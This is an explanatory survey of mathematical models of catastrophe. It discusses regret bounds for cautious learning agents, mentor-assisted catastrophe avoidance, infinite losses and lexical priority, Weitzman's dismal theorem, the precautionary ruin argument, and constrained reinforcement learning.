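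The average distance to an input can be infinite even though every input is at a finite distance. Suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average. The average regret over possible runs is therefore infinite, although the regret in any actual run is finite.

Many standard learning algorithms start by trying every action at least once, which, by the theorem, can make the expected loss infinite. Delaying the first attempt by a fixed number of rounds does not help, and neither does making the attempt with a fixed positive probability, because a positive fraction of an infinite expected loss is still infinite.

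The second theorem shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input is at distance T, so inputs are less familiar when the horizon is longer. Committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − LT in a bad one. Until the agent first commits, it sees the same things in both worlds, so its probability q of ever committing is the same in both. Its expected regret is at least q(LT − 1) in the bad world, because a single commitment loses that much, and at least (1 − q)T in the good world, because an agent that never commits misses a reward of 1 in every round. With L = 1, these bounds add up to at least T − 1, so the expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the worlds.

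Unbounded losses raise the Heaven or Hell problem again, except that the agent risks one enormous loss rather than a permanent state. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in these conditions.

### Learning inside a trusted region

If the input distribution doesn't change as T grows, sublinear regret is possible. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains outside a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin. It divides the region into small cubes and keeps a running average of the agent's rewards in each. If even an optimistic estimate of the reward in a cube is negative, the agent never commits there again. Otherwise it commits and learns more about that cube.

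The radius limits the cost of a single mistake to about L ln T. With L = 1, that is about 7 if the horizon is 1,000 rounds and 14 if it is a million. The agent can afford many such losses while it learns, because they are tiny compared with the total reward at stake. Ignoring constants, expected regret grows no faster than

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ² measures the noise. The first term comes from learning inside the region. The second comes from abstaining outside it, which costs the agent at most 1 each time.

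The first term depends heavily on n, the number of values that describe the input. Ignoring logarithms, the agent needs a horizon 8 times as long to halve its average regret when n = 1, and about 4,000 times as long when n = 10. The logarithms also matter. With n = 1 and a million rounds, T^(2/3)(ln T)² is about 1.9 million, whereas an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. The bound therefore shows that average regret eventually vanishes but gives little information about horizons of this length.

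The second term can also shrink very slowly. In one of Liaw and Plaut's simulations, the inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that the average distance is infinite. At a horizon of T = 500,000, about 5% of inputs lie outside the trusted region. Halving that share requires doubling ln T, which means increasing the horizon to about 250 billion.

The paper's simulations used one-dimensional inputs and horizons of up to 500,000 rounds, with each run repeated ten times. In half of the simulations, committing always earned 1, and in the other half it earned 1 − |x|, so the agent should commit only near the origin. The simulations compared the paper's algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard method that explores without caution.

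| Inputs | Reward for committing | Lipschitz UCB1 | Always abstaining | Trusted-region algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, extremes very rare | 1 | Does well | Worst possible | Does well |
| Cauchy, extremes common | 1 | Does well | Worst possible | Does well |
| Gaussian, extremes very rare | 1 − \|x\| | Does well | Regret grows like T | Does well |
| Cauchy, extremes common | 1 − \|x\| | Very high regret | Regret grows like T | Does well |

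Caution therefore made a large difference only when extreme inputs were common and committing on them was disastrous. Liaw and Plaut describe the simulations as an illustration, not a rigorous test. The algorithm must be given L and the noise level in advance. Its guarantee also requires an option to abstain that is always safe, and an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait as a car often can.

### How irreparable the losses are

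Liaw and Plaut call an error irreparable if it loses the agent about T in a single round, because the agent's average regret in that run cannot then be small. But in the next round the agent still has the same two actions, and the input still comes from the same distribution. If it loses M, it can make up the loss in M rounds at a reward of 1 per round. A loss of 1,000 cannot be made up if only 500 rounds remain, but it can if 5,000 remain.

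They acknowledge in their conclusion that any given error is no longer catastrophic over a long enough horizon, and they suggest using trap states to model errors that are unconditionally catastrophic.

The difference affects how the agent should respond to a longer horizon. If there are traps, it should be more cautious. In Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, a longer horizon makes the trusted region larger, so the agent takes risks it would otherwise have refused. This makes sense if a longer future gives the agent more time to make up a loss, but not if the agent could lose that future.

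A modeller can still represent a permanent fall as a single loss. Suppose the agent in version B plays Bold in the first of 100 periods and falls. If it would otherwise have played Cautious in the remaining 99 periods, it loses 1 in each of them. The modeller could instead subtract 99 from its total immediately and let it continue in Normal. The total is 1.5 either way, because the agent earns 1.5 from Bold and the subtraction cancels the 99 it earns afterwards in Normal.

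| Horizon | Single loss equal to the permanent fall |
|---|---|
| 100 periods | 99 |
| 1,000 periods | 999 |
| 1,000,000 periods | 999,999 |
| Infinite, γ = 0.99 | 99 |
| Infinite, no discounting | Infinite |

The fall is the same in every row, so the size of the loss depends only on how much of the future the modeller counts, and the loss is unbounded only when that future is unbounded.

Even with the right number for the loss, the two models differ. A fall in period 60 of 100 should lose the agent only 40, but rewards in Liaw and Plaut's model do not depend on the date. The agent can also fall more than once. If it plays Bold in all 100 periods and always returns to Normal, it has a 26% chance of falling at least twice, and it would be penalized again for losing a future it had already lost.

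The regret guarantee does not carry over either. Suppose committing at an input a distance d from the origin causes a permanent fall, which the modeller represents as a loss of T − 1. Committing at the origin earns more than 0, so L, the limit on how fast rewards can change with the input, must be greater than (T − 1)/d. The regret bound is proportional to L, so it grows faster than T and guarantees nothing. This limit rules out a disaster close to a familiar input unless the loss is small compared with the horizon.

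### Catastrophe as an infinite loss

A modeller could avoid choosing a finite penalty for catastrophe by giving it a value of minus infinity. This works if some policy carries no risk of catastrophe, although a large enough finite penalty often works too. If every action carries some risk, they all have an expected value of minus infinity and therefore tie.

Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a patient who will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but each may cause a fatal reaction. The probability of a fatal reaction is 0.2 for the first drug, 0.01 for the second and 0.00000001 for the third. If a death has infinite disvalue, expected utility theory permits the doctor to give any of the three drugs or no treatment at all.

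The same thing happens in the running example if Cautious has a 0.1% chance of causing a permanent fall each period. Always playing Cautious and always playing Bold then both have a value of minus infinity, although the agent lasts ten times as long on average by always playing Cautious.

Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe, which relies on a drop in expected value, also fails. If extinction is worth minus infinity and already has some probability, expected value is minus infinity both before and after any event. The drop is therefore undefined, and even extinction does not meet the definition.

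### The dismal theorem

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to price climate risk. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that an expected loss can be infinite even if no single outcome is infinitely bad. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1 and future consumption is C. He makes the standard economic assumption that an extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η = 2 and future consumption is 1% of present consumption, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much then as it is now.

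The uncertain quantity is Y, the logarithm of C. If Y has a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of very low values falls faster than the value of an extra unit of C rises, so the expected value of an extra unit is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data replaces the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which has a "fat" tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls only as a power of their size. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially as Y falls, which is faster than the probability declines, so its expected value is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up any amount now for one certain extra unit later.

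More observations make the tail thinner, but never enough to make the average loss finite. Liaw and Plaut's first theorem has the same structure, except that losses grow only in proportion to distance, so it needs a distribution whose average distance is infinite. Looking only at the worst cases would not help in either model, since the average loss in those cases is also infinite.

Weitzman then makes the expectation finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. He derives it from how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the value that economists put on a statistical life. With η = 2, valuing civilisation at 100 times annual consumption implies a minimum of about 1% of present consumption, where an extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much as now. Valuing it at 1,000 times annual consumption implies a minimum of about 0.1%,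 where an extra unit is worth about a million times as much as now. By the dismal theorem, the expected value of an extra unit rises without limit as the value put on civilisation rises, however much data people have.

Weitzman argues that making the number finite does not solve the problem, because the answer then depends on a bound that nobody knows how to set. The single loss in version B has the same weakness, since it can be 99 or 999,999 depending on the horizon.

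The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem needs strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he considers a simpler case in which the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k. Expected utility is then finite if k + 2 is greater than α, his measure of risk aversion. For example, it is finite when k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but not when k = 1 and α = 3.5. A fat tail is therefore not enough by itself to make expected utility infinite. Weitzman's choice to give a fat tail to the logarithm of consumption, not to consumption itself, also matters because it makes extremely low consumption far more probable.

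Nordhaus also finds the preferences in the model unrealistic. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 10 to the power of minus one million. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, since societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would also be ruinous.

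He also objects that the theorem contains no choice of policy. If no one can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they may make expected utility infinitely negative without affecting what anyone should do. This is a strong point against reading the theorem as advice, because a decision depends on the difference between policies. But that difference can also be infinite if some policy reduces the chance of the worst outcomes.

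Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about the evidence. As a crude illustration, Weitzman assumed a 1% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C. Nordhaus replies that evidence about past climates sets an upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases. He also finds that the tail of past collapses in consumption is not fat enough for the theorem to apply. However, history is weak evidence about extinction because it contains no case in which everyone's consumption fell to zero.

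Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of these objections. Even if warming has a limit, he argues, the damage is limited only by something like the value of civilisation. He adds that Nordhaus's own climate models use the same type of utility function, so if it gives extreme results, those models are fragile too. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that no universal rule determines when benefit–cost analysis applies.

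### Putting catastrophe first

Lexical priority is another way philosophers have proposed to treat catastrophe as worse than any ordinary loss without using infinity. One consideration has lexical priority over another if no amount of the second can outweigh the first. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies the idea to severe environmental harm.

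Smith gives each outcome a list of utilities instead of one. A death might be (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). We compare two actions by their expected utilities in the first position, and use the second only to break ties. The three drugs score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 in the first position, so the doctor has to choose the third.

In the running example, we could put the permanent fall in the first position and discounted reward in the second. If Cautious again has a 0.1% chance of causing a fall each period, both policies eventually lead to a fall. They therefore tie in the first position, and the agent plays Cautious because it has the higher discounted reward.

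But even a tiny difference in risk outweighs any amount of reward. Suppose the agent has another action, Shelter, which earns 0 and lowers the chance of a fall from 0.1% to 0.0999% per period. Over 100 periods, Shelter reduces the total risk from 9.52% to 9.51%. The agent must still choose Shelter every time and give up all its reward.

Huemer (2010) turns this into a general objection in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. If avoiding catastrophe has priority whenever there is any chance of one, the rule is absurdly demanding, because almost every action carries some chance of catastrophe. If it has priority only when catastrophe is certain, the rule almost never applies. The remaining option is to set a threshold of risk, but then two acts can each be permissible while doing both is not. With a threshold of 1.5%, the agent in version B may play Bold once, at a risk of 1%, but not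 twice, at a risk of 1.99%. His own example is a criminal court that may convict only when the chance of innocence is low enough. Each conviction is acceptable, but after enough trials the court has almost certainly punished an innocent person.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical priority against this kind of objection, and Smith builds on its proposal to ignore risks below a threshold. The proposal would permit driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a one in 100 million chance of a fatal accident. But the result can depend on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. If one pill in a pile of 100 million is poisoned and the modeller treats the choice of each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome has a probability of one in 100 million. A rule that ignores such small probabilities would ignore everything that could happen. Smith proposes ignoring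 risks based on how abnormal the outcome would be, rather than how improbable it is.

A threshold on individual actions also lets risks accumulate. An agent that ignores a one in 100 million chance of a permanent fall in each period has a 63% chance of falling within 100 million periods. The modeller can prevent this by applying the threshold to the whole policy, as Moldovan and Abbeel do with their safety level. That also removes the conflict between one play of Bold and two, because the agent chooses a complete plan instead of judging each play separately. But then whether an action is permissible depends on how many risks the agent will take later.

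## The probability of surviving every round

An agent that faces a small risk in every round can aim to maximise its chance of surviving them all. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build a learning model on this objective in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input describing its situation and chooses an action. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The hazard is 1 minus the payoff. In version B of the running example, where a fall is permanent, Cautious has a payoff of 1 and Bold a payoff of 0.99.

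The chain rule of probability turns these payoffs into the chance of surviving the whole run:

P(survive all T rounds) = P(survive 1) × P(survive 2 | survived 1) × … × P(survive T | survived 1 to T − 1)

Each factor on the right is one round's payoff, so the agent's chance of survival is the product of its payoffs. This holds even if the rounds are not independent, because each payoff is conditional on the agent having survived so far.

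Most learning theory adds payoffs instead. Suppose one agent plays Bold 100 times, while another plays Cautious 99 times and once takes an action that is certain to be fatal. Each agent's payoffs add up to 99, but the first has a 36.6% chance of surviving and the second has no chance.

### Why a vanishing average is not enough

Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of surviving every round minus the agent's. Sublinear regret would allow any number of mistakes as long as they became rare enough. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a hazard of 1/√T in each of T rounds. With 10,000 rounds, the hazard is 1% per round, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

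| Hazard in each of T rounds | Sum of the hazards | Survival, T = 100 | Survival, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | 0.003% | 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 1/T | 1 | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| 1/T² | 1/T | 99.0% | 99.99% |

As T grows, the average hazard tends to zero in every row, but the sum tends to zero only in the last. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret must tend to zero. They note that earlier work using the geometric mean of payoffs has the same problem as using the average. In the first row, the geometric mean at 10,000 rounds is 0.99, although the chance of surviving all of them is almost zero.

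Sums are still useful in the proofs. If the mentor is at least as safe as the agent in every round, the difference between their probabilities of surviving every round is at most the difference between their summed hazards. If the agent's extra hazards add up to 0.01%, it is at most 0.01 percentage points less likely than the mentor to survive the run.

### What a mentor can and cannot make possible

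The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by querying the mentor, and the number of queries must grow more slowly than T.

The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that if the agent uses the mentor's action from another input, its chance of surviving that round differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The later result for MDPs relies on a similar assumption about nearby states.

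This assumption is not enough. The paper's impossibility theorem states that worst-case regret tends to 1 if the number of queries grows more slowly than T. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to. The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and every future input in advance.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a hazard that rises from zero at the edges to L/2 times the section's width in the middle. The safe action varies at random between sections, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one.

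Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. If there are 31,623 sections, it never asks about roughly 97% of them and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries a hazard of at most one in 63,000, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 2%. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

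Safety becomes possible again if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. The positive theorem assumes that the agent knows this class, and that one of two conditions holds:

- The class has finite VC dimension, and the inputs are "smooth". The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Smooth inputs come from distributions that never concentrate too heavily on a small region.
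- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity that allows an adversary to choose each input exactly.

These are standard conditions for learning without catastrophic risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell conclude that if the agent can ask for help and local generalization holds, anything learnable without catastrophic risk is still learnable when that risk is present.

Their algorithm works much like the later one for MDPs, with a background learner that gives less weight to policies that disagree with the mentor. The learner keeps mistakes rare, and the agent limits the hazard of each one by asking for help with unfamiliar inputs. If each input is a single number, the agent makes about 100 mistakes in a million rounds, each with a hazard of about one in 10,000, for a total of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. It asks the mentor for help roughly 100,000 times.

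When n numbers describe the input, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), again ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound requires a horizon 8 times as long when n is 1 and about two million times as long when n is 10.

For simple rules on a single number, such as braking when an obstacle is closer than some distance, the paper gives a second algorithm with explicit constants. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer there. When it has used an interval many times, it cuts the interval in half and asks again. If L is 1 and inputs lie between 0 and 1, the agent can get through a million rounds with at most 0.4% more risk than the mentor and at most 158,000 queries. Ordinary online learning cannot handle such threshold rules when an adversary picks the inputs, but this algorithm can because a mistake close to the threshold adds very little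 risk.

The guarantee depends on local generalization. Without it, a single wrong action could be fatal however similar the situation was to a familiar one, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that regret again tends to 1, even for a simple class of policies and smooth inputs. The guarantee therefore does not cover a disaster that depends on a tiny difference between two situations.

### Surviving forever

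These results concern a fixed number of rounds. Over infinitely many rounds, none of which is certain to be fatal, the probability of surviving every round is positive if and only if the hazards add up to a finite number.

If the hazards in the first T rounds add up to H, the chance of surviving those rounds is at most e^(−H), which tends to zero if H grows without limit as T increases. If the total is finite, the hazards after some round add up to less than 1/2. An agent that survives that round has a probability of more than 1/2 of surviving all later ones. Since it has some chance of getting that far, its chance of surviving every round is above zero.

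It isn't enough for the hazard to fall towards zero. If the hazard in round t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of surviving T rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

which tends to zero. If the hazard is 1/(t + 1)², it falls fast enough, and the chance of surviving forever is exactly 1/2.

Researchers on nuclear war reached similar results decades ago. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) considers a yearly probability of war that falls by a constant factor each year. The probability that war ever happens is then below 1, whatever the initial yearly probability. War eventually happens with probability 1 if the yearly probability never falls, or if the proportion by which it falls each year itself shrinks at a constant rate.

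In *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, the political scientist Nye (2022) quotes a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin. If the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year after that, the yearly probabilities add up to 5%, so the probability that a nuclear war ever happens is about 5%.

### The ruin argument

The best-known use of compounding hazards outside learning theory is an argument for precaution. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, start from a gambler who loses everything and cannot keep playing. Someone who accepts a one in 10,000 risk of ruin and survives has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat every real risk of total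 ruin "as if it were inevitable".

"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" argues that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to everyone unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe. The paper applies this rule to genetically modified crops, on the grounds that they could spread harm through the whole food system. It exempts small amounts of nuclear energy because, it argues, the damage from an accident would stay local.

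The engineer Hellman had made the same argument about deterrence in *Nuclear War*. Someone who keeps playing Russian roulette will last a hundred times as long, on average, with a 600-chamber revolver as with a six-chamber one, but will still eventually be shot. Hellman therefore thought that halving the number of nuclear weapons would only delay nuclear war, and that people would have to give up the threat of force altogether.

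If the hazard stays above some fixed level, the probability of surviving every round approaches zero, even if the rounds are not independent. This weakens one of Nye's objections, that human decisions are more like loaded dice than coin flips. Nye points out that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 *because* it had come so close in 1962. Such dependence keeps ruin from being certain only if it continues to lower the hazard fast enough for the sum over all rounds to stay finite. A single reduction, like a revolver with more chambers, does not achieve this. Garwin's reductions do because they continue every year.

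The practical conclusion is harder to defend. A one in 10,000 risk accumulates only if people take it repeatedly. The claim that they will is a prediction about their policy, and they could adopt a different one. For example, they could accept one in 10,000 the first time and halve the risk they accept each time after that, so the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues are right that judging each risk separately is dangerous, but a limit on the total risk would address that danger without forbidding every risk.

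The probability of long-run survival also depends on how likely it is that the hazard exists at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology carries a 1% hazard in every period, and a 90% chance that it carries none. The chance of surviving forever is then 90%. Treating ruin as inevitable would wrongly put this chance at zero, though 90% may well be too low to justify the technology.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This has the same problem as other arguments that assume an infinite loss, because every option that carries some risk of ruin becomes equally bad. A commenter on a blog post by the statistician Gelman (2015) objects that if the total welfare of everyone who could ever live is finite, ruin only prevents that total from growing further, so the loss is finite too.

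### The hazards of doing nothing

The ruin argument is based on the hazards of acting. If inaction is also hazardous, the same reasoning implies that inaction leads to ruin too. The economist Lusk (2014), in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, says the risk of modified crops should be compared with that of other ways of growing food. He endorses another critic's comparison of the argument to an experiment without a control. Gelman is more sympathetic to the argument. He is wary of appeals to the "burden of proof", which remind him of one-sided bets, but agrees that risks that could strike everyone at once need different treatment from car crashes.

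Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero. Life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years, so they see no need to treat ordinary natural events as a threat of ruin. But a long record of survival shows only that a hazard is small, and by the ruin argument even a tiny constant hazard is eventually fatal. By calling such risks practically zero, they accept that some constant hazards are small enough to live with. They also warn that interventions meant to prevent harm often create new systemic risks, and recommend removing the source of a threat instead.

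Suppose that Cautious has a 0.1% hazard of permanent loss in each period. The agent can instead spend ten periods on a transition, with a 1% hazard in each, to reach a state with no hazard. Over 100 periods, both plans give a survival probability of about 90%. Over 1,000 periods, the probability falls to 37% under Cautious but stays at about 90% with the transition. Only the transition gives any chance of surviving forever, but a policy of never raising the hazard would rule out the transition.

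*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies this possibility for technology as a whole. In its simplest model, the hazard depends on the current level of technology and is always above zero. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Faster progress along the same path shortens the time spent at each level, which lowers the total hazard if that total is finite and makes no difference if it is infinite.

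The model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. As people become richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard may rise at first and later fall fast enough to make long-term survival possible.

Acceleration can also lower the chance of survival if safety measures do not speed up with everything else. In one of their examples, the hazard is technology multiplied by an index of other conditions, which falls over time as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard summed over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the sum is infinite and the chance is zero.

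The disagreement with Taleb and colleagues depends largely on where the hazard comes from. If each new technology is an experiment with its own chance of disaster, stopping the experiments stops the hazard, and precaution makes sense. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stagnation can reduce this kind of risk. But if existing technologies are already dangerous, stopping new experiments leaves their hazards in place. In a later version of their paper (2025), they conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero.

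Compounding also affects how much a temporary improvement is worth. If the hazard is 1% per round for 1,000 rounds, removing it from one round leaves the chance of surviving them all at about 0.004%. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk often go wrong by focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period.

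### What the product leaves out

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, a catastrophe either happens or does not, and nothing afterwards affects the result. So the modeller must first decide which falls are catastrophes. If only permanent losses qualify, each play of Bold has a hazard of 0 in version A, 1% in B and 0.99% in C, where the agent has one slim chance of recovery. If every fall qualifies, the hazard is 1% in all three.

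The probability of surviving every round also doesn't depend on when a catastrophe happens. A 10% hazard in the first of 1,000 rounds and a 10% hazard in the last both give a survival probability of 90%, but the agent loses an average of 100 rounds in the first case and a tenth of a round in the second.

Under this objective, all ways of surviving are equally good. As with the viability kernel, an agent stuck in Stagnation counts as a complete success unless the modeller declares that state a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that an agent should also earn high reward. They leave the extension to MDPs as an open problem, which Plaut and other colleagues took up in 2025.

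Another limitation is that the model judges the mentor and the agent on the same inputs, even when the agent's own actions led to them. If the agent drives too close to a pedestrian to stop, it incurs no regret for the crash, because the mentor would crash from there too. The modeller can avoid this by counting the point of no return as the catastrophe.

### A mentor who is doomed

Regret cannot exceed the mentor's chance of survival. If that chance tends to zero, every agent has subconstant regret, including one that fails in the first round. If the mentor has a 1% chance of failing in each round, its probability of surviving 1,000 rounds is about 0.00004, so no agent's regret can exceed that.

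Plaut, Zhu and Russell point this out. They think that any high-stakes use of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This advice works for a surgical robot, which a hospital can decide not to use, but it helps less when every available option carries some hazard. If the best possible policy has a hazard of 0.1% per round, a mentor who follows it has only a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. We can therefore infer less about the agent from a small regret as the horizon grows.

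The sum of payoffs is more informative here. The paper proves that its algorithm also has subconstant regret when payoffs are added, and this guarantee rules out reckless agents even when the mentor is doomed. If the mentor's hazard is 1% per round, an agent that is certain to fail in the first round has a regret of at least 0.99. If instead the agent's extra hazards add up to one percentage point over the whole run, its chance of surviving to any given round is at least about 99% of the mentor's, though both are almost certain to fail within 1,000 rounds.

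## Zero-violation constraints

Engineers often want an agent to earn as much as it can while keeping some kind of harm below a fixed limit. They usually model this as a constrained MDP, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The cost records harm, such as a collision, and the modeller sets a budget b for it. The agent then looks for the policy with

the highest E[r₁ + … + r_H] such that E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ b

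where H is the number of periods in an episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the model to a 1999 book by Altman. Extra reward cannot make up for exceeding the budget, so the modeller does not have to decide how much reward a collision is worth.

Suppose that in version B of the running example, an episode lasts 100 periods, each fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.05 falls per episode. An agent that plays Bold in k periods falls with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 4.9% for five periods and 5.9% for six. It therefore plays Bold only in the last five periods, when a fall would lose it the least reward, and not in the last 41 as it would without the constraint. (If the agent may randomize, it can use up the rest of the budget by playing Bold a sixth time in about one episode in ten.)

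### Averages, probabilities and certainties

Wachi and colleagues' survey lists seven kinds of constraint. Some limit the average cost, some limit the probability of failure, and the strictest allow no failure.

A limit on the expected number of failures also limits the probability of failing at all, because that probability is never higher than the expected number. But the two can differ widely. A 5% chance of one failure and a 0.05% chance of 100 failures both give an expected number of 0.05. In version A, where the agent can get up and fall again, playing Bold throughout an episode leads to 0.92 falls on average, but the chance of at least one fall is 63%. In version B, the agent can fall only once, so the two measures are equal.

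*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) lets the modeller directly limit the probability of a violation, for example by requiring a drone to have at least a given probability of finishing a flight without a collision. The team trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although the experiments did not meet all the assumptions of their theory.

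A stricter constraint applies to every possible run. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give the agent a damage budget that it must not exceed, with probability 1. They calculate the smallest budget k that makes action a safe in state s:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over actions a′ of k(s′, a′)]

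The maximum covers every next state with positive probability, however small. In the running example, Cautious needs a budget of 0 and Bold needs 1. Bold would still need a budget of 1 if the chance of a fall were one in a billion. With a budget of 0, the agent has to stay in the viability kernel.

With a budget of 1, the constraint restricts the agent more in version A than in version B. In A, the agent may play Bold until its first fall, but must play Cautious once it has returned to Normal. In B, it may always play Bold, because it can't fall twice. A constraint that counts falls can therefore restrict an agent less when falls are permanent than when they are temporary.

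The modeller can correct this by assigning a cost to each period the agent spends fallen. Playing Bold in the first of 100 periods then has an expected cost of 0.99 in version B, but about 0.1 in version A. However, the cost of a permanent fall then depends on the length of the episode, and a fall in the last period has no cost.

### When good episodes cancel bad ones

An agent that doesn't yet know the costs may exceed its budget while it learns them. Learning theorists measure this as "violation", the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the budget. Because violation depends on expected cost, an agent that plays Bold five times per episode in version B has zero violation, even in the episodes where it falls.

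Researchers use the word "safe" for several different guarantees:

| Guarantee | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| The final policy's expected cost is within the budget | Any amount of violation during learning, and then as many failures as the budget allows |
| Total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes T | Total violation without limit, though the average per episode tends to zero |
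| Total violation stays below a constant | Serious violations while the agent is learning |
| Zero violation with probability 1 − δ | As many failures as the budget allows and, with probability δ, more |
| Zero cost with probability 1 | No failure, if the model is right |

Total violation also depends on whether episodes below the budget can cancel episodes above it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) allows this when measuring violation during learning. Suppose the agent in version B plays Bold ten times per episode for 500 episodes and then only Cautious for another 500. It exceeds the budget by a total of 22.8 falls in the first half and stays below it by 25 in the second, so its total violation is zero.

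*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) instead uses "strong" violation, which adds up only the excesses, so the same agent has a violation of 22.8. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity "positive" violation.

Cancellation is reasonable if only the total matters. A company that flies 1,000 cheap drones and expects to lose up to 50 may not care whether it loses them early or late. But if each flight carries a different passenger, extra safety on later flights does not protect the passengers on earlier ones. Zuo and colleagues give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm.

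### Exploring within the budget

Learners that avoid violation altogether need prior knowledge. Liaw and Plaut point out that zero-violation results usually rely on two assumptions: the learner has a policy whose cost is below the budget by a known amount, called slack, and there is a limit on how badly it can violate the constraint at each step. Together, these assumptions let the learner explore aggressively with some known probability.

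A method from Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this works. The learner knows a safe policy with an expected cost γ, which is less than the budget b, and knows that no episode can cost more than d. Before each episode, it chooses the safe policy with probability ψ and a new policy otherwise. At first, it has to assume that the new policy will cost d, so it chooses ψ to make the average cost equal the budget:

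ψγ + (1 − ψ)d = b, so ψ = (d − b)/(d − γ)

In version B, Cautious has a cost of 0, the budget is 0.05 and an episode can contain at most one fall, so the agent follows Cautious with probability ψ = 0.95. In the other 5% of cases, it may try a policy that is certain to cause a permanent fall. This still counts as zero violation because the expected cost is 0.05, which equals the budget.

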